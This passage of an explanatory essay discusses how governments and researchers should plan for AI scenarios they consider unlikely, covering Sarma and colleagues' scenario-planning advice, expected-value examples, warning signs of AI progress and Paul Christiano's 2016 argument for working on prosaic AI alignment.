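The gap is therefore poor evidence that existing capabilities will take decades to spread, and the history of electricity is a better guide. Researchers who want to learn what experts think about deployment have to ask them about it directly, as Karger and colleagues did with working hours.

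### Why plan for an unlikely scenario?

Planners can have good reasons to spend time on a scenario they don't expect. Sarma and colleagues recommend concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly those that governments are underprepared for. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, events that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely they are.

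These criteria don't consistently favour either kind of scenario. The campaign against hospitals meets them because many hospitals have weak defences. The events in AI 2027 would have far greater consequences, and governments have even less experience of anything like them. A single badly designed block of flats is plausible, but building inspectors already know how to deal with one.

Planners still need a rough idea of probability. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would save $1 billion if criminals attacked hospitals on a large scale. The chance of that is 30 percent, so the programme's expected benefit is $300 million. The second would save $100 billion in a catastrophe that needs a breakthrough. If the chance of that catastrophe is 1 percent, the second programme is better because its expected benefit is $1 billion, but at 0.1 percent the benefit falls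 to $100 million and the first is better.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Planners who consider only how bad an outcome would be can justify spending almost any amount on it, which leaves less money for present problems. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies over new ones. But if powerful AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe.

They therefore favour measures useful in many futures, such as government teams that can test AI systems and track their progress. They would tie other policies to different kinds of evidence. Security agencies should respond as soon as a dangerous ability exists, because a few people could misuse it before it spreads. Help for workers can depend on what happens to jobs, but governments need to set up the programmes in advance.

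Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs that should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. As of December 2026, neither has clearly happened. METR's figure for project length is about one week, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August. But if task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach four-week projects by about mid-2027. Sarma and colleagues do not want such signs to trigger policies automatically, because people will argue about what each one means. Governments also changed little when AI passed earlier milestones.

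People who agree on the forecasts may still want different policies. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public and economists had fairly similar expectations for growth and employment. Yet 57 percent of the public supported a government guarantee of a job for every adult who wants one, compared with 14 percent of economists.

### Christiano's case for prosaic AI

Researchers face a similar choice when they decide which future AI to make safe. In a 2016 essay, *Prosaic AI Alignment*, Paul Christiano considered what he called "prosaic" AI, which could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new insight into how intelligence works. Developers might build it by training much larger neural networks with methods like those they already used. This was an extrapolation scenario, since the AI of 2016 was nowhere near human level.

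Christiano thought prosaic AI was possible, but his case for working on it didn't require it to be the most likely kind. Researchers could start at once because they could already study the methods and run experiments with them, which they couldn't do with undiscovered methods. If prosaic AI arrived soon, they would also have little time to begin the work later. And some of the results might still be useful if AI turned out to need new ideas.

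This can outweigh probability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose advanced AI has a 30 percent chance of being prosaic and a 70 percent chance of needing a new insight. A year of research now would lower the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points in the first case, but by only 0.2 points in the second because researchers would be guessing at the design. Research on prosaic AI then lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points (0.3 × 2) and research on the unknown design by 0.14 points (0.7 × 0.2), so the less likely scenario is the better one to work on.

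One objection is that researchers may choose a problem because it is easy to study. If a new kind of AI fails in completely different ways, much of their work could be wasted. Christiano's choice looks good so far because developers have made a lot of progress with large neural networks, although the transformer and reasoning models both came after his essay.

His reasoning also applies to existing-capability scenarios. A hospital can now test its defences against the models that criminals can buy, and fix the weaknesses it finds. It can't run that test against an AI that nobody has built, even if its managers are convinced one is coming.
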